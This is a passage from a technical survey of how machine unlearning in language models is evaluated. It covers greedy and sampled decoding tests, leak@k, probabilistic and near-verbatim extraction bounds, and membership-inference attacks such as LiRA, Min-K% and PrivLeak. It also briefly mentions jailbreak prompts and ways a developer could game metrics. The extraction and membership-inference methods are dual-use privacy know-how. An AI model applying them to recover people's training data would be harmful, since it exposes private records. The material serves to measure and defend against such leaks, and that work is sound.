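Two older measures separate the two approaches. As *UNDIAL* (2024) defines them, Memorization Accuracy checks whether the model's top-ranked token matches the original under teacher forcing, while Extraction Likelihood has the model continue the text from each point and measures how many short word sequences the continuation shares with the original. Running the model from every point takes a lot of compute, so *UNDIAL* tests only every fortieth token.

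*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses the same two measures and counts unlearning as successful when both averages fall below the model's scores on text it has not trained on. This baseline is more realistic than random guessing and does not require a retrained model. However, it works only if the unseen text is about as predictable as the forget set.

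### Right wording, wrong fact

Word overlap is a poor measure when the sensitive fact is a small part of the sentence. In the Carmen Montenegro example, the model got the genre wrong and still scored 0.71, because most of the reference answer repeats the question.

ROUGE-L fails more badly in another of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples. The question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date, and the reference answer repeats the place and date before giving the name, Moshe Ben-David. The retrained model also repeated the place and date but named the author as Amos Golan. Ten of the reference's 13 words appear in its answer in the same order, so its recall is 0.77. A model unlearned with NPO revealed the correct name in one of its sampled answers, "The full name of the author is Moshe Ben-David", but that answer's recall is only 0.38. ROUGE-L therefore indicates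 more leakage from the retrained model, which never learned the name, than from the model that revealed it.

Defenders of text-based testing can answer that this is a problem with the scoring, since anyone who reads the two answers can tell which contains the name. The scoring could use short reference answers, as MUSE does, or measure meaning instead of word overlap. Reisizadeh and colleagues tried cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two sentences, but a wrong answer about Carmen Montenegro scored 0.826 and a correct answer about another author scored 0.868, which leaves little room for a threshold between wrong and correct answers.

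They therefore use two other kinds of scorer for TOFU. The first is an entailment model, a classifier that returns 1 if the generated answer implies the reference and 0 otherwise. The second is a model judge, a language model that receives the question, the reference and the generated answer, and outputs yes if the answer conveys the essential information and no if it doesn't. The judge here is OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Both scorers marked the wrong genre as wrong and the correct answer about the other author as right.

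These scorers also make errors, and deciding what counts as the essential information takes judgement. In one example, the reference answer is that Ji-Yeon Park writes about leadership, with a focus on personal growth, professional development and organisational effectiveness. The generated answer mentions leadership and growth but omits organisational effectiveness, and the entailment model accepts it. This seems reasonable for a test of forgetting, since the main fact has leaked, but strictly speaking the answer does not imply the whole reference.

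The overall results also leave room for doubt. Under greedy decoding, the entailment classifier found the fact to be forgotten in only 34.3% of the original model's answers, even though that model had trained on those facts. It also found the fact in 8.3% of the retrained model's answers. The first figure could mean that the original model, which is small, learned the facts poorly, or that the classifier rejected correct answers that were missing a detail. The second could come from lucky guesses by the retrained model or false positives from the classifier. Separating these explanations would require people to judge a sample of the answers and compare their verdicts with the classifier's.

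The judge's scores followed much the same pattern as the entailment scores. This is some reassurance, but two automatic scorers can share a bias, and any scoring errors carry over into the leak scores. Researchers have also tested, on larger collections of models, how well ROUGE and other measures separate trained from untrained models.

### One path and one wording

A better scorer cannot detect a fact that is missing from the model's answer. Greedy decoding produces only one answer to each prompt, and unlearning may have changed that answer while leaving the fact recoverable through other prompts or sampled answers. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing the input raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. A developer who trains against the benchmark's own questions may be teaching the model to avoid those questions.

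Testers can meet part of this objection by fixing a set of paraphrased questions in advance and decoding each one greedily, which keeps the test repeatable. The measures that Lee, Kim and Jo compare include versions of ROUGE for paraphrased prompts and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. A fixed set will still miss some wordings, as will any test of finite length.

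The objection that greedy decoding follows only a single path is harder to answer. Defenders reply that researchers need a common test to rank methods. If one group samples ten answers at a temperature of 0.2 and another samples a hundred at 1, the difference in their scores may come entirely from the settings. Reisizadeh and colleagues, who argue against relying on greedy decoding, accept that it makes comparison convenient and fair, and they report that the ranking of methods stays mostly the same under sampling.

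A ranking of unlearning methods shows only which one leaks least, and even the best may still leak. Someone who has asked a company to delete their data wants to know whether the company's model can still produce it. A greedy-decoding test on a fixed set of prompts can show that it does, but passing is only weak evidence that the model won't produce the data from other prompts or under random sampling.

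Greedy decoding's advantage in repeatability is also smaller than it appears. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran their sampling evaluation on TOFU 25 times with different random seeds. Their score, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. Its standard deviation was about 0.001 for k = 1 and 0.007 for k = 128. Sampling gives stable results if the tester draws enough answers and reports the settings.

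Sampling takes more computation than greedy decoding, since they drew 200 answers to each of 400 questions and greedy decoding needs only one per question. For the small model they tested, though, generating all 80,000 answers took ten minutes and scoring them took another thirty. The extra computation matters more for large models and long passages, where a tester who can generate only one answer per prompt still has good reason to use greedy decoding.

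## The view that content is recoverable if the model gives it enough probability

A greedy test checks only one of the answers a model can give to a prompt, and users may well see others. Deployed models commonly sample, and *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* points out that people who use a model through its API can often choose the decoding scheme. They can also send the same prompt as many times as they like. On this view, forgotten content is recoverable if it is probable enough to appear within the number of attempts someone will make, even if greedy decoding doesn't produce it.

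Repeated attempts matter most when the person asking can recognise a success. Someone who gets a credit card number on the twentieth try can do as much harm with it as someone who gets it on the first, because a payment form will reject the nineteen wrong numbers, just as a login page will reject wrong passwords. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that for passwords and social security numbers, a leak in a small fraction of samples can be as serious as a frequent one. Even if each person asks only once, a secret with a probability of one in ten thousand will reach about a hundred of every million people who ask.

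Testers therefore need a way to decide from the probabilities whether content is recoverable. Several measures exist, but the simplest ones lose the information that matters most for this decision.

### Averages over tokens

TOFU reports the length-normalised probability of the reference answer. But the number of attempts someone needs to recover the answer depends on the probability of the whole text, which normalising removes. The three texts below have the same normalised score.

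| Length in tokens | Length-normalised probability | Sequence probability | Samples for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.0009 | about 2,400 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 6 × 10⁻³¹ | about 4 × 10³⁰ |

Anyone could get the first text by sampling in a minute, but nobody will ever get the third that way, even though the model predicts the tokens of both equally well.

An average can also hide a large drop in the probability of the token that matters. Suppose a 20-token answer contains one name, and unlearning cuts the name's probability to 0.01 while every other token stays at 0.98. The length-normalised probability is still 0.78, which suggests the model remembers the answer well, yet the full answer appears in fewer than 1% of samples. Adding more predictable words to the answer would raise the length-normalised probability further.

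TOFU's other probability measure, the truth ratio, compares a right answer with wrong ones. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each reference answer and write five false answers that follow the same template. If ã is the paraphrase and the â are the false answers, the truth ratio is

R = average of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) over the false answers ÷ P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|),

where |â| and |ã| are the lengths in tokens. A ratio well below 1 means that the model prefers the truth, and a ratio near 1 means that it has no clear preference. The paraphrase is there because finetuning can inflate the probability of one particular wording, and the test is supposed to measure knowledge of the fact. (TOFU's main score, Forget Quality, compares these ratios with the retrained model's.)

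The ratio doesn't show how probable the answers are in absolute terms. Suppose the model gives the paraphrase a normalised probability of 0.40 and the false answers an average of 0.20, so the ratio is 0.5. If unlearning then divides all of these probabilities by 100, the ratio is still 0.5, but the model will practically never write any of the answers. The ratio is therefore useful for testing whether the model still prefers the truth, but misleading as a test of whether a user will see the answer. It also depends on how plausible GPT-4's false answers are, since a model with no knowledge of the author may still give implausible ones a low probability.

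### Counting the attempts

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* proposes a measure that converts sequence probability into the number of attempts needed to extract a text. The tester gives the model the opening of a training text and samples n continuations independently. The text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the probability that at least one continuation exactly matches the original is p or more.

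Let p_z be the probability that a single sample matches. One sample misses with probability 1 − p_z, and because the samples are independent, all n miss with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. At least one match therefore has probability 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ, and the definition requires

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p.

Rearranging gives (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by log(1 − p_z), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

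n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

In the earlier example, Pythia 12B completes the passage 16.2% of the time, so it needs 40 attempts for a 99.9% chance of producing it at least once. When p_z is small, the formula gives about 0.7/p_z attempts for an even chance, 2.3/p_z for 90% and 3/p_z for 95%.

The tester can calculate p_z without sampling. During generation, a model needs each token before it can compute the distribution for the next one. A known text supplies all the preceding tokens from the start, so a single teacher-forced pass gives the distribution at every position. The tester then applies the decoding scheme to each distribution, for example by keeping the top 40 tokens and rescaling, and multiplies the resulting probabilities of the true tokens. The product is the exact probability that sampling would produce the text. As a check, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations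 for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed frequencies agreed with the calculated probabilities.

The tester can use the same forward pass to split the text into opening and continuation at any point, changing only which token probabilities to multiply. The pass also covers any temperature, because the logits at each position stay the same. A greedy test would need a new run for each opening. An outsider whose interface returns only text still has to sample to estimate the probability.

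The choice of decoding scheme can make a text look safer than it is. Top-k sampling with k = 40 gives zero probability to any text that contains a token ranked 41st or lower at its position, so the text will never appear, however many attempts are made. Plain sampling from the same model could still produce it. The share of extractable texts therefore levels off under top-k sampling as the number of attempts, n, grows. A developer who pushed one token of each passage meant to be forgotten down to 41st place would get a perfect score at k = 40, even if the model had kept the rest of the passage intact.

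### The most revealing of k answers

The formula above applies to one exact string, but a fact can leak in many wordings. Reisizadeh and colleagues deal with this by sampling answers and scoring each one from 0 to 1 with whatever scorer suits the task, such as ROUGE-L, an entailment classifier or a model judge. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected value of the highest score among k independent answers S₁ … S_k to the same question:

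leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)].

If the scorer gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, this is 1 − (1 − p_z)ᵏ, the same quantity as before. With any other scorer, we can't compute it directly by teacher forcing, because nobody can list all the wordings in advance.

The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw k answers and take the best score. This is correct on average but noisy, because one lucky or unlucky draw decides the result. A better estimate comes from drawing more answers than necessary, say n, and averaging the best score over every possible group of k among them. There is no need to go through the groups one by one. With the scores in ascending order, s₍₁₎ to s₍ₙ₎, and s₍₀₎ set to 0, the average is

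Σⱼ (s₍ⱼ₎ − s₍ⱼ₋₁₎) × [1 − C(j−1, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The part in square brackets is the share of groups that contain at least one answer from position j or higher.

If five answers score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2, there are ten possible pairs. The best score reaches 0.2 in nine pairs, 0.5 in seven and 1 in four. Multiplying each increase in score by the share of pairs that reach it gives an estimate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.59. The average score of a single answer is 0.34, and a tester who drew just two answers could have recorded a best score as low as 0 or as high as 1. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the estimate over all groups is unbiased and never has a higher variance than the best score from a single batch.

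Benchmarks average leak@k over all the questions in the forget set, so very different risks can produce the same score. A score of 0.1 could mean that a tenth of the questions leak every time, or that every question leaks in a tenth of the trials. A person whose record is in the forget set needs the figure for the questions about them.

### What a clean set of samples proves

If a tester draws a hundred answers and none of them leaks, the true leak probability could still be a few per cent. Scholten and colleagues calculate upper bounds on this probability. The bounds hold for any model because they assume nothing about the shape of its output distribution.

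For a yes-or-no scorer, they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical result that gives the largest leak probability still reasonably compatible with the number of leaks observed. If S of n samples leaked and the tester accepts a risk α of being wrong, the bound is the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S. With no leaks, it simplifies to 1 − α^(1/n). After a hundred clean samples, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the next answer leaks with a probability of at most 3.0%. One leak in a hundred raises the bound to 4.7%.

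A 3% chance of a leak per answer matters when someone can ask repeatedly, because 64 attempts would produce at least one leak about 85% of the time. A hundred clean samples can't rule out a rate that high. Showing that the probability is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean samples for each prompt.

Graded scores need a different bound, which comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It limits how far the observed distribution of scores can be from the true one. The chance that the next answer scores above x is at most

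(share of samples that scored above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

At 95% confidence, the added margin is 0.12 for a hundred samples and 0.04 for a thousand. For a model with no leaks in a hundred samples, the bound is 12% with this margin and 3% under Clopper–Pearson. The first bound is looser because it holds for every value of x at once. A tester who can choose one cut-off in advance would do better to use it to convert each score to yes or no and then apply the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound.

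The paper derives similar bounds on the mean score and its standard deviation. For development, where a guarantee matters less, it offers the ED score, the sample mean plus two standard deviations. Suppose one model's answers always score 0.1, while another's score 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Both have a mean of 0.1, but their ED scores are 0.1 and 0.7. The second model is more dangerous if the harm comes from occasional full leaks.

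These guarantees account only for randomness in sampling. Scholten and colleagues assume a perfect judge of whether an answer leaks, but no existing scorer is perfect. Each bound also applies to only one prompt at one decoding setting. With 400 questions at 95% confidence, up to 20 of the bounds could be wrong on average.

### Near copies

The probability of an exact string can badly understate how often a model reproduces a text, because it excludes copies that differ by even one comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, an older open model from Meta, completes one passage exactly in 14.3% of samples. Two slightly different versions have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. Together, the three give at least about a 36% chance of a recognisable copy.

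The researchers want to know the total probability of all continuations close to the original, allowing up to five edits in 50 tokens. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. They can't add up this probability directly because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from the original by two replacements or fewer. Sampling would work in principle, but if the total is one in a thousand, an estimate with a standard error of 10% requires about 100,000 samples per passage.

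Their solution is a version of beam search that follows the same rules as top-k sampling. With the paper's settings, it goes as follows.

1. The model reads the opening of the passage. The search takes the 40 likeliest next tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and keeps the best 20 as partial continuations.
2. It extends each of the 20 by its own 40 likeliest next tokens, which gives 800 candidates. The probability of each candidate is the product of its token probabilities so far.
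3. It keeps the 20 most probable candidates, discards the others and repeats the previous step.
4. At the 50th token it skips the final cut, so up to 800 complete continuations remain.
5. The tester removes those that are more than five edits from the original and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

The sum is a lower bound on the total, since the continuations it adds up are all different and their probabilities are exact. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound is 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact text. For another passage, the researchers also drew 10,000 samples as a check, and the bound was 89% of the estimate from those samples.

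Such a narrow search works because a likely continuation consists mostly of top-ranked tokens. A token ranked second or lower has a probability of at most 0.5, so a continuation with ten such tokens has a probability of at most 0.5¹⁰, which is less than one in a thousand. Any 50-token continuation more likely than that must therefore use the top-ranked token in at least 41 positions, and a beam of 20 is easily wide enough to keep it.

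A refined version also drops a partial continuation as soon as it can no longer finish within five edits, which leaves more room in the beam for candidates that can. The search needs only a running total of mismatches if the tester counts only replacements, but it has to track the best possible alignment if insertions and deletions also count, because a later edit can repair an earlier shift.

Unlearning could cause this search to miss a passage. The paper proves that a continuation always survives if its probability stays above 1/(B + 1) at every step, where B is the number of candidates kept. For a beam of 20 this is 4.8%, so the search would certainly find Case A's answer, whose probability never falls below 19.7%. But if unlearning has made twenty other tokens more likely than a passage's first token, the search drops the passage at the first step and never returns to it. The bound may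 then be zero even if everything after that token is intact. Testers can guard against this by also computing the exact text's probability with teacher forcing, and adding it to the bound if the search missed that text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* found that on low-probability passages the exact calculation captured some probability that the near-copy bound had missed.

Allowing five edits makes sense for a page of prose but not for a card number, where one wrong digit makes the copy useless. The allowance also misses paraphrases, so the tester has to go back to sampling and a judge to detect them.

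### Dependence on settings and prompts

Critics can fairly object that this approach gives no single answer, because the score changes with the temperature, the top-p or top-k cut-off, the prompt and the wording the tester looks for. Two honest testers who choose these differently could report risks for the same model that differ by orders of magnitude.

It is reasonable for the result to depend on the decoding settings, because the risk does too. A service that runs at a low temperature gives its users different text from one that runs at a high temperature. A tester can measure at the settings the service uses or, if users can change them, report the worst result over the range they can reach. For exact text, this takes almost no extra work. People who download a model can choose any setting, so a test of an open model is informative only if it covers the full range.

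Prompts are harder, because nobody can try them all and some of them reveal the answer. In an extreme case, the prompt contains the whole passage and an instruction to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* ran this test on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data, and the model repeated 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones at the same rate. The high score for the training passages was no evidence of memory. The paper recommends fixing the whole procedure in advance, including the model, the decoding scheme, the prompts and the scoring, and running it on comparable unseen text. Any help a prompt gives with both kinds of text then cancels out. This makes a positive result trustworthy, but a negative one applies only to the prompts tested.

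A developer can also lower the score without removing any knowledge from the model. Scholten and colleagues propose an unlearning method that reduces the entropy of the model's answers on the forget set, concentrating the probability on a few outputs. If those outputs are harmless, repeated sampling keeps producing them. An opposing term in the loss keeps the answers to other questions varied. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that successful unlearning should leave answers on the forget set varied and exclude only the sensitive tokens. Scholten and colleagues' method may well protect users at ordinary settings, but someone who controls the temperature could raise it and spread the probability out again.

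### Choosing a threshold

The formulas connect n, p and p_z, but they don't determine which values count as forgotten. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* leaves the choice open, because a risk that is acceptable for a stock phrase may be intolerable for someone's personal data. It suggests starting from the number of queries an attacker could realistically make and ensuring that extraction would take more than that. A company can enforce such a limit by restricting queries to its own service, but not once people have downloaded the weights.

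A threshold can also separate memory from good guessing, and a threshold for that purpose can be set from data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* collects passages that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training cut-off, and scores them the same way as the training passages. Suppose there are 999 unseen passages and the tester accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. The threshold is then the tenth-highest score among the unseen passages, and a training passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher.

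The right probability threshold depends heavily on the length of the continuation. Under greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of 10-token training continuations, with a false-positive rate of 1.84% on unseen text. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. When the researchers scored by probability instead, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while a 50-token continuation needed only nine in a million.

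So a probability can be far too high to be a coincidence but too low to matter to any user. On books, the calibrated thresholds went no higher than 10⁻²¹. Sampling a passage with that probability would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of success, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. The paper therefore reserves the term "extractable memorization" for text that clears the calibrated threshold and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of queries. The query limit in its example, 100,000, is a judgement about attackers, so the objection still applies to that condition.

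### Short answers and large numbers of samples

With enough attempts, sampling will produce any short answer, whether or not the model ever learned it. The bus-route number 669, which the retrained model also produced within 64 samples, is a real example. Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest looking at how leak@k grows instead of picking a single k, and they fit the curve

leak@k = 1 − (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ),

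in which a larger γ means faster growth. If leak@1 is 0.1, a γ of 0.05 gives a leak@100 of 0.29, and a γ of 0.2 gives 0.64. This describes the growth well enough to compare methods, but under the formula every model with a positive γ approaches a leak@k of 1 eventually. It can't show how much of the growth is guessing.

Models rarely reproduce long texts by guessing. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 unseen emails. Given 500,000 attempts per email, the model had at least a 90% chance of reproducing a 50-token continuation at least once for 0.3% of them, compared with 4.4% of emails from the training data. The comparison is loose because the training emails came from the energy company Enron and the unseen ones from a collection for testing spam filters, but the difference in style is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

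For short answers, the number of samples has to be small enough to leave a gap between the unlearned model's chance of giving the right answer at least once and that of a retrained model, which can only guess. For example, the unlearned model might give the right city with a probability of 0.10 per sample, and the retrained model with a probability of 0.02.

| Number of samples, k | 1 | 10 | 20 | 64 | 200 |
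|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The difference peaks at around 20 samples and has almost disappeared by 200. A tester who looked only at the unlearned model's score at 200 would report a complete leak, even though a model that never saw the answer would score nearly the same. For a short fact, a high leak@k shows that a user can obtain the answer. To tell whether training on the forget set contributed, the tester also needs the retrained model's score at the same k.

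## The view that forgetting means matching a model that never saw the text

A model retrained without the text can also guess some answers, so greedy and sampling tests often need its results for comparison. The view behind membership tests defines success by that comparison. Unlearning means removing the influence of some data, so it has succeeded when nobody can tell the unlearned model from one that was never trained on the data, regardless of what either model writes.

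This is the most demanding of the three standards, because it includes the other two. If the unlearned model behaves identically to one that never saw the text, every greedy or sampling test gives the same result on both, apart from chance. The standard also covers harms that occur even when the model doesn't output the text. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record a developer has removed from a diagnostic model. An outsider who works out that the record was in the training data can link the patient to the disease.

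### The membership game

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) adapt it to unlearning as a game between a challenger and an attacker.

1. The challenger trains a model, chooses a forget set from the training data and unlearns it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, they pick a text from the forget set. On tails, they draw a text from the same source that the model never saw.
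3. The attacker receives the text and the unlearned model, and guesses how the coin fell.

The attacker knows the training and unlearning procedures and can draw more text from the source. If unlearning produces the same range of models as retraining, even the best attacker will be right only half the time. The comparison needs a range of models because training is partly random, so two models retrained on the same data differ a little.

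Most attackers compute a score for the text and guess "member" if it is above some threshold. The AUC measures how well the score works across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. If three forgotten texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three unseen texts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the forgotten text scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, and the AUC is 0.78. An AUC near 0 is as informative to an attacker as one near 1, because the attacker can reverse every guess.

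### Scores from a single model

The attacks that need the least compute use only the model under test. The simplest score is the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the tokens. It equals minus the logarithm of the length-normalised probability, so a text with a normalised probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Models usually have a lower loss on text they were trained on.

But some text, such as a repetitive list, has a low loss whether or not the model has seen it. The zlib score corrects for this by dividing the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a common compression program. If two texts both have a loss of 0.5, but one compresses to 50 bytes and the other to 200, their scores are 0.01 and 0.0025. The model is more likely to have seen the second text, because it predicts that text just as well though it is much less repetitive.

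Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable k% of a text's tokens. The idea is that a text the model has never seen should contain at least a few words to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose two texts have ten tokens each. Eight tokens in each text have a probability of 0.9, and the other two have 0.3 each in the first text and 0.02 each in the second. The average losses are 0.33 and 0.87. With k set to 20, Min-K% uses only the two least probable tokens in each text and gives −1.2 and −3.9, a much wider gap.

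Min-K%++ also accounts for how the model spreads its probability over the alternatives. At each position, it takes the true token's log-probability, subtracts the average log-probability under the model's own distribution, and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the lowest k% of these scores, as before. If the true token has a probability of 0.3 and a single alternative has 0.7, the token's score is −1.5. If seventy alternatives share the 0.7 equally, the score is +1.5, because the true token is now much more probable than any alternative.

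These scores and the sequence probability can all be computed from a single teacher-forced pass. Membership tests based on these scores therefore use the same information as the probability tests and differ only in what they compare it with. The tester judges whether a passage is extractable by comparing its probability with the number of attempts someone might make, and judges membership by comparing it with the probabilities of similar texts that the model never saw.

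### A separate test for each text

Applying one loss threshold to every text is crude because texts differ so much in predictability. A routine weather report may have a lower loss in a model that never saw it than an unusual poem has in a model that trained on it. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, avoids this problem by building a separate test for each text. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and records the probability p that each gives to the text. The attacker then rescales each probability to log(p / (1 − p)) and fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the text and another to the values from models that did not. To judge whether the model under test trained on the text, the attacker compares how likely its value is under each curve.

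Hayes and colleagues change one step for unlearning. Their first group of models trains on the text and then unlearns it, using the same method as the developer. With N₁ and N₀ for the heights of the unlearned and retrained curves at the observed value, the probability that the text was in the training data is

N₁ / (N₁ + N₀).

Suppose the retrained models give an answer a typical probability of 0.12 and the unlearned models give it 0.03. On the rescaled axis these are about −2.0 and −3.5. Suppose also that both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model under test gives the answer a probability of 0.04, or −3.2 on the rescaled axis, the unlearned curve is about fifteen times as high as the retrained one there, and the probability of membership is 94%. An attacker who looked only for high probabilities would have concluded that the model never saw this text.

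The researchers first tried the attack on image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train in large numbers. They trained 256 classifiers and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per classifier, which produced 10,240 unlearned models for each method. Before unlearning, both the adapted LiRA and the best attack with a single rule for all images were right more than 78% of the time. Against the two strongest unlearning methods, the single-rule attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which makes the unlearning look nearly successful. LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the single-rule attack. Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, though, so an attack that takes less compute may be good enough for choosing a method even if it can't establish that the method works.

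They then finetuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 invented ones. The invented examples were random strings, private facts such as a named person's salary, and false answers to simple questions. After finetuning, greedy decoding reproduced every invented response. The researchers then unlearned one group at a time. When they did this by training further on the other data, LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private facts or the false answers. The model had seen the data fifteen times, which makes the attack easier than it would be for a text seen once in pretraining. Even so, a developer who had used only the weaker attack could have wrongly concluded that the unlearning had worked.

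Averages over the forget set can also hide the harm that unlearning does to some people. In the image experiments, every method left some forgotten images easier to identify than before. One method, which combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, also made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify, probably because repeated training on the retain set encourages overfitting.

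### PrivLeak

MUSE's privacy test, which the suppressed news articles failed, uses Min-K% to separate the forget set from held-out texts. The score is

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model,

which Lee and colleagues report as a percentage. They set up the comparison so that less familiar text scores higher. The original model knows the forgotten articles well, so its AUC is close to 0 and its PrivLeak is −99.8. The retrained model's AUC on the news articles is 0.47. If unlearning raises the AUC to 0.97, PrivLeak is (0.97 − 0.47) / 0.47, or about 106%.

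The table shows some of their news results. The overlap and question scores run from 0 to 100. All the AUCs except the retrained model's are calculated from PrivLeak values.

| Model | Overlap with forgotten articles | Questions about retained articles | PrivLeak | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 55.2 | −99.8 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.47 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.49 |
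| NPO with ordinary training on the retain set | 1.2 | 40.5 | 105.8 | 0.97 |
| NPO with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set | 26.9 | 45.4 | −95.8 | 0.02 |

The two NPO models differ only in how the researchers protected the retain set, but they fail in opposite directions. The model with the penalty produces continuations almost as different from the real articles as the retrained model's, so it nearly passes a text test. On the membership test, however, it is barely distinguishable from the original model.

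Gradient ascent used alone gives by far the best PrivLeak of the unlearned models, but the resulting model can no longer answer any questions. Its AUC is close to 0.5 because it predicts forgotten and unseen articles equally badly. A membership result, like a low overlap score, therefore means little unless the model still works.

With a baseline of 0.47, an attack that does no better than guessing gives a PrivLeak of about 6%, just outside the benchmark's five-point limit. Scores with this baseline can range from −100% to 113%, so two scores equally far from zero, one positive and one negative, are not equally close to their limits.

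On the Harry Potter novels, gradient ascent alone scored −25.0, which is too little unlearning by the benchmark's standard, although the model's continuations no longer overlapped with the novels. The score may be this low because the retrained model's own AUC was well above 0.5. If it was 0.67, a model with an AUC of exactly 0.5 would score about −25. Lee and colleagues note that differences between the forget set and the held-out text can move the baseline away from 0.5.

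### Forget Quality

TOFU compares the unlearned model with the retrained model in a different way. Its main score, Forget Quality, uses the truth ratio from the previous section, which measures how strongly a model prefers a true answer to false ones. The tester computes this ratio with both models for every question in the forget set, then compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Forget Quality is the p-value of this test (*Temper-Then-Tilt*, 2026). A high value means that the ratios provide little evidence of a difference between the models.

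The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose that gap occurs at 0.6, with half of the unlearned model's ratios below that value and a quarter of the retrained model's. The statistic is then 0.25. With 40 questions, the size of TOFU's smallest forget set, the p-value is about 0.16, and a tester would probably accept the unlearning. With 400 questions, the size of TOFU's 20-author forget set, the same gap gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. Forget Quality therefore measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, and only indirectly the size of the difference. A small forget set can produce a good score because there is too little data to detect a failure.

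Pooling many questions in this way comes from dataset inference, which *RKLD* (2024) names as the inspiration for Forget Quality. Dataset inference tests whether a model trained on a whole collection, so it can combine signals that are too weak to be conclusive for any one text. Because Forget Quality also pools its evidence, it can't show whether a particular person's record has left a trace.

The result also depends on how the reference answers are worded. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) plotted the unlearned model's loss on each answer against the retrained model's, using both the original answers and paraphrases. Both the loss distributions and Forget Quality depended heavily on the wording. An unlearned model could match the retrained one on GPT-4's paraphrases but differ from it on the original answers that the unlearned model had trained on.

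Readers also have to check which version of the score a paper reports. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* reports the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so a perfect score is 0 and worse scores are negative. *SOUL* (2024) reports 1 minus the p-value and counts a high score as success, which it takes to indicate a wider divergence between the forget and retain sets.

### Over-suppression

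Many tests of forgetting are one-sided, because a model passes whenever the text's probability or the output's similarity to the original is below a limit. Comparing the model with a retrained one is a two-sided test, so it can also detect over-suppression.

For example, a retrained model might give a passage a length-normalised probability of 0.40. A one-sided test with an upper limit of 0.45 would fail an unlearned model that gives it 0.70 and pass one that gives it 0.05, although a probability so far below 0.40 also reveals that the passage was in the original training data. For the patient in the earlier example, suppressing the record too much could reveal the same thing as suppressing it too little.

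In the PaLM 2 experiment, the random strings were hardest to identify after two epochs of unlearning (two passes through the data). By the tenth epoch, the attack was as accurate as it had been before unlearning, because the strings' losses had become extremely large. A developer tracking only the loss would have seen its steady rise as progress.

Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping each string from unlearning once its log-probability had fallen to the average among retrained models. Many of the dropped strings kept losing probability, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to all random strings. LiRA was still more than 75% accurate at the end. Stopping at the right moment is therefore difficult even with a known target for every text, which most developers don't have.

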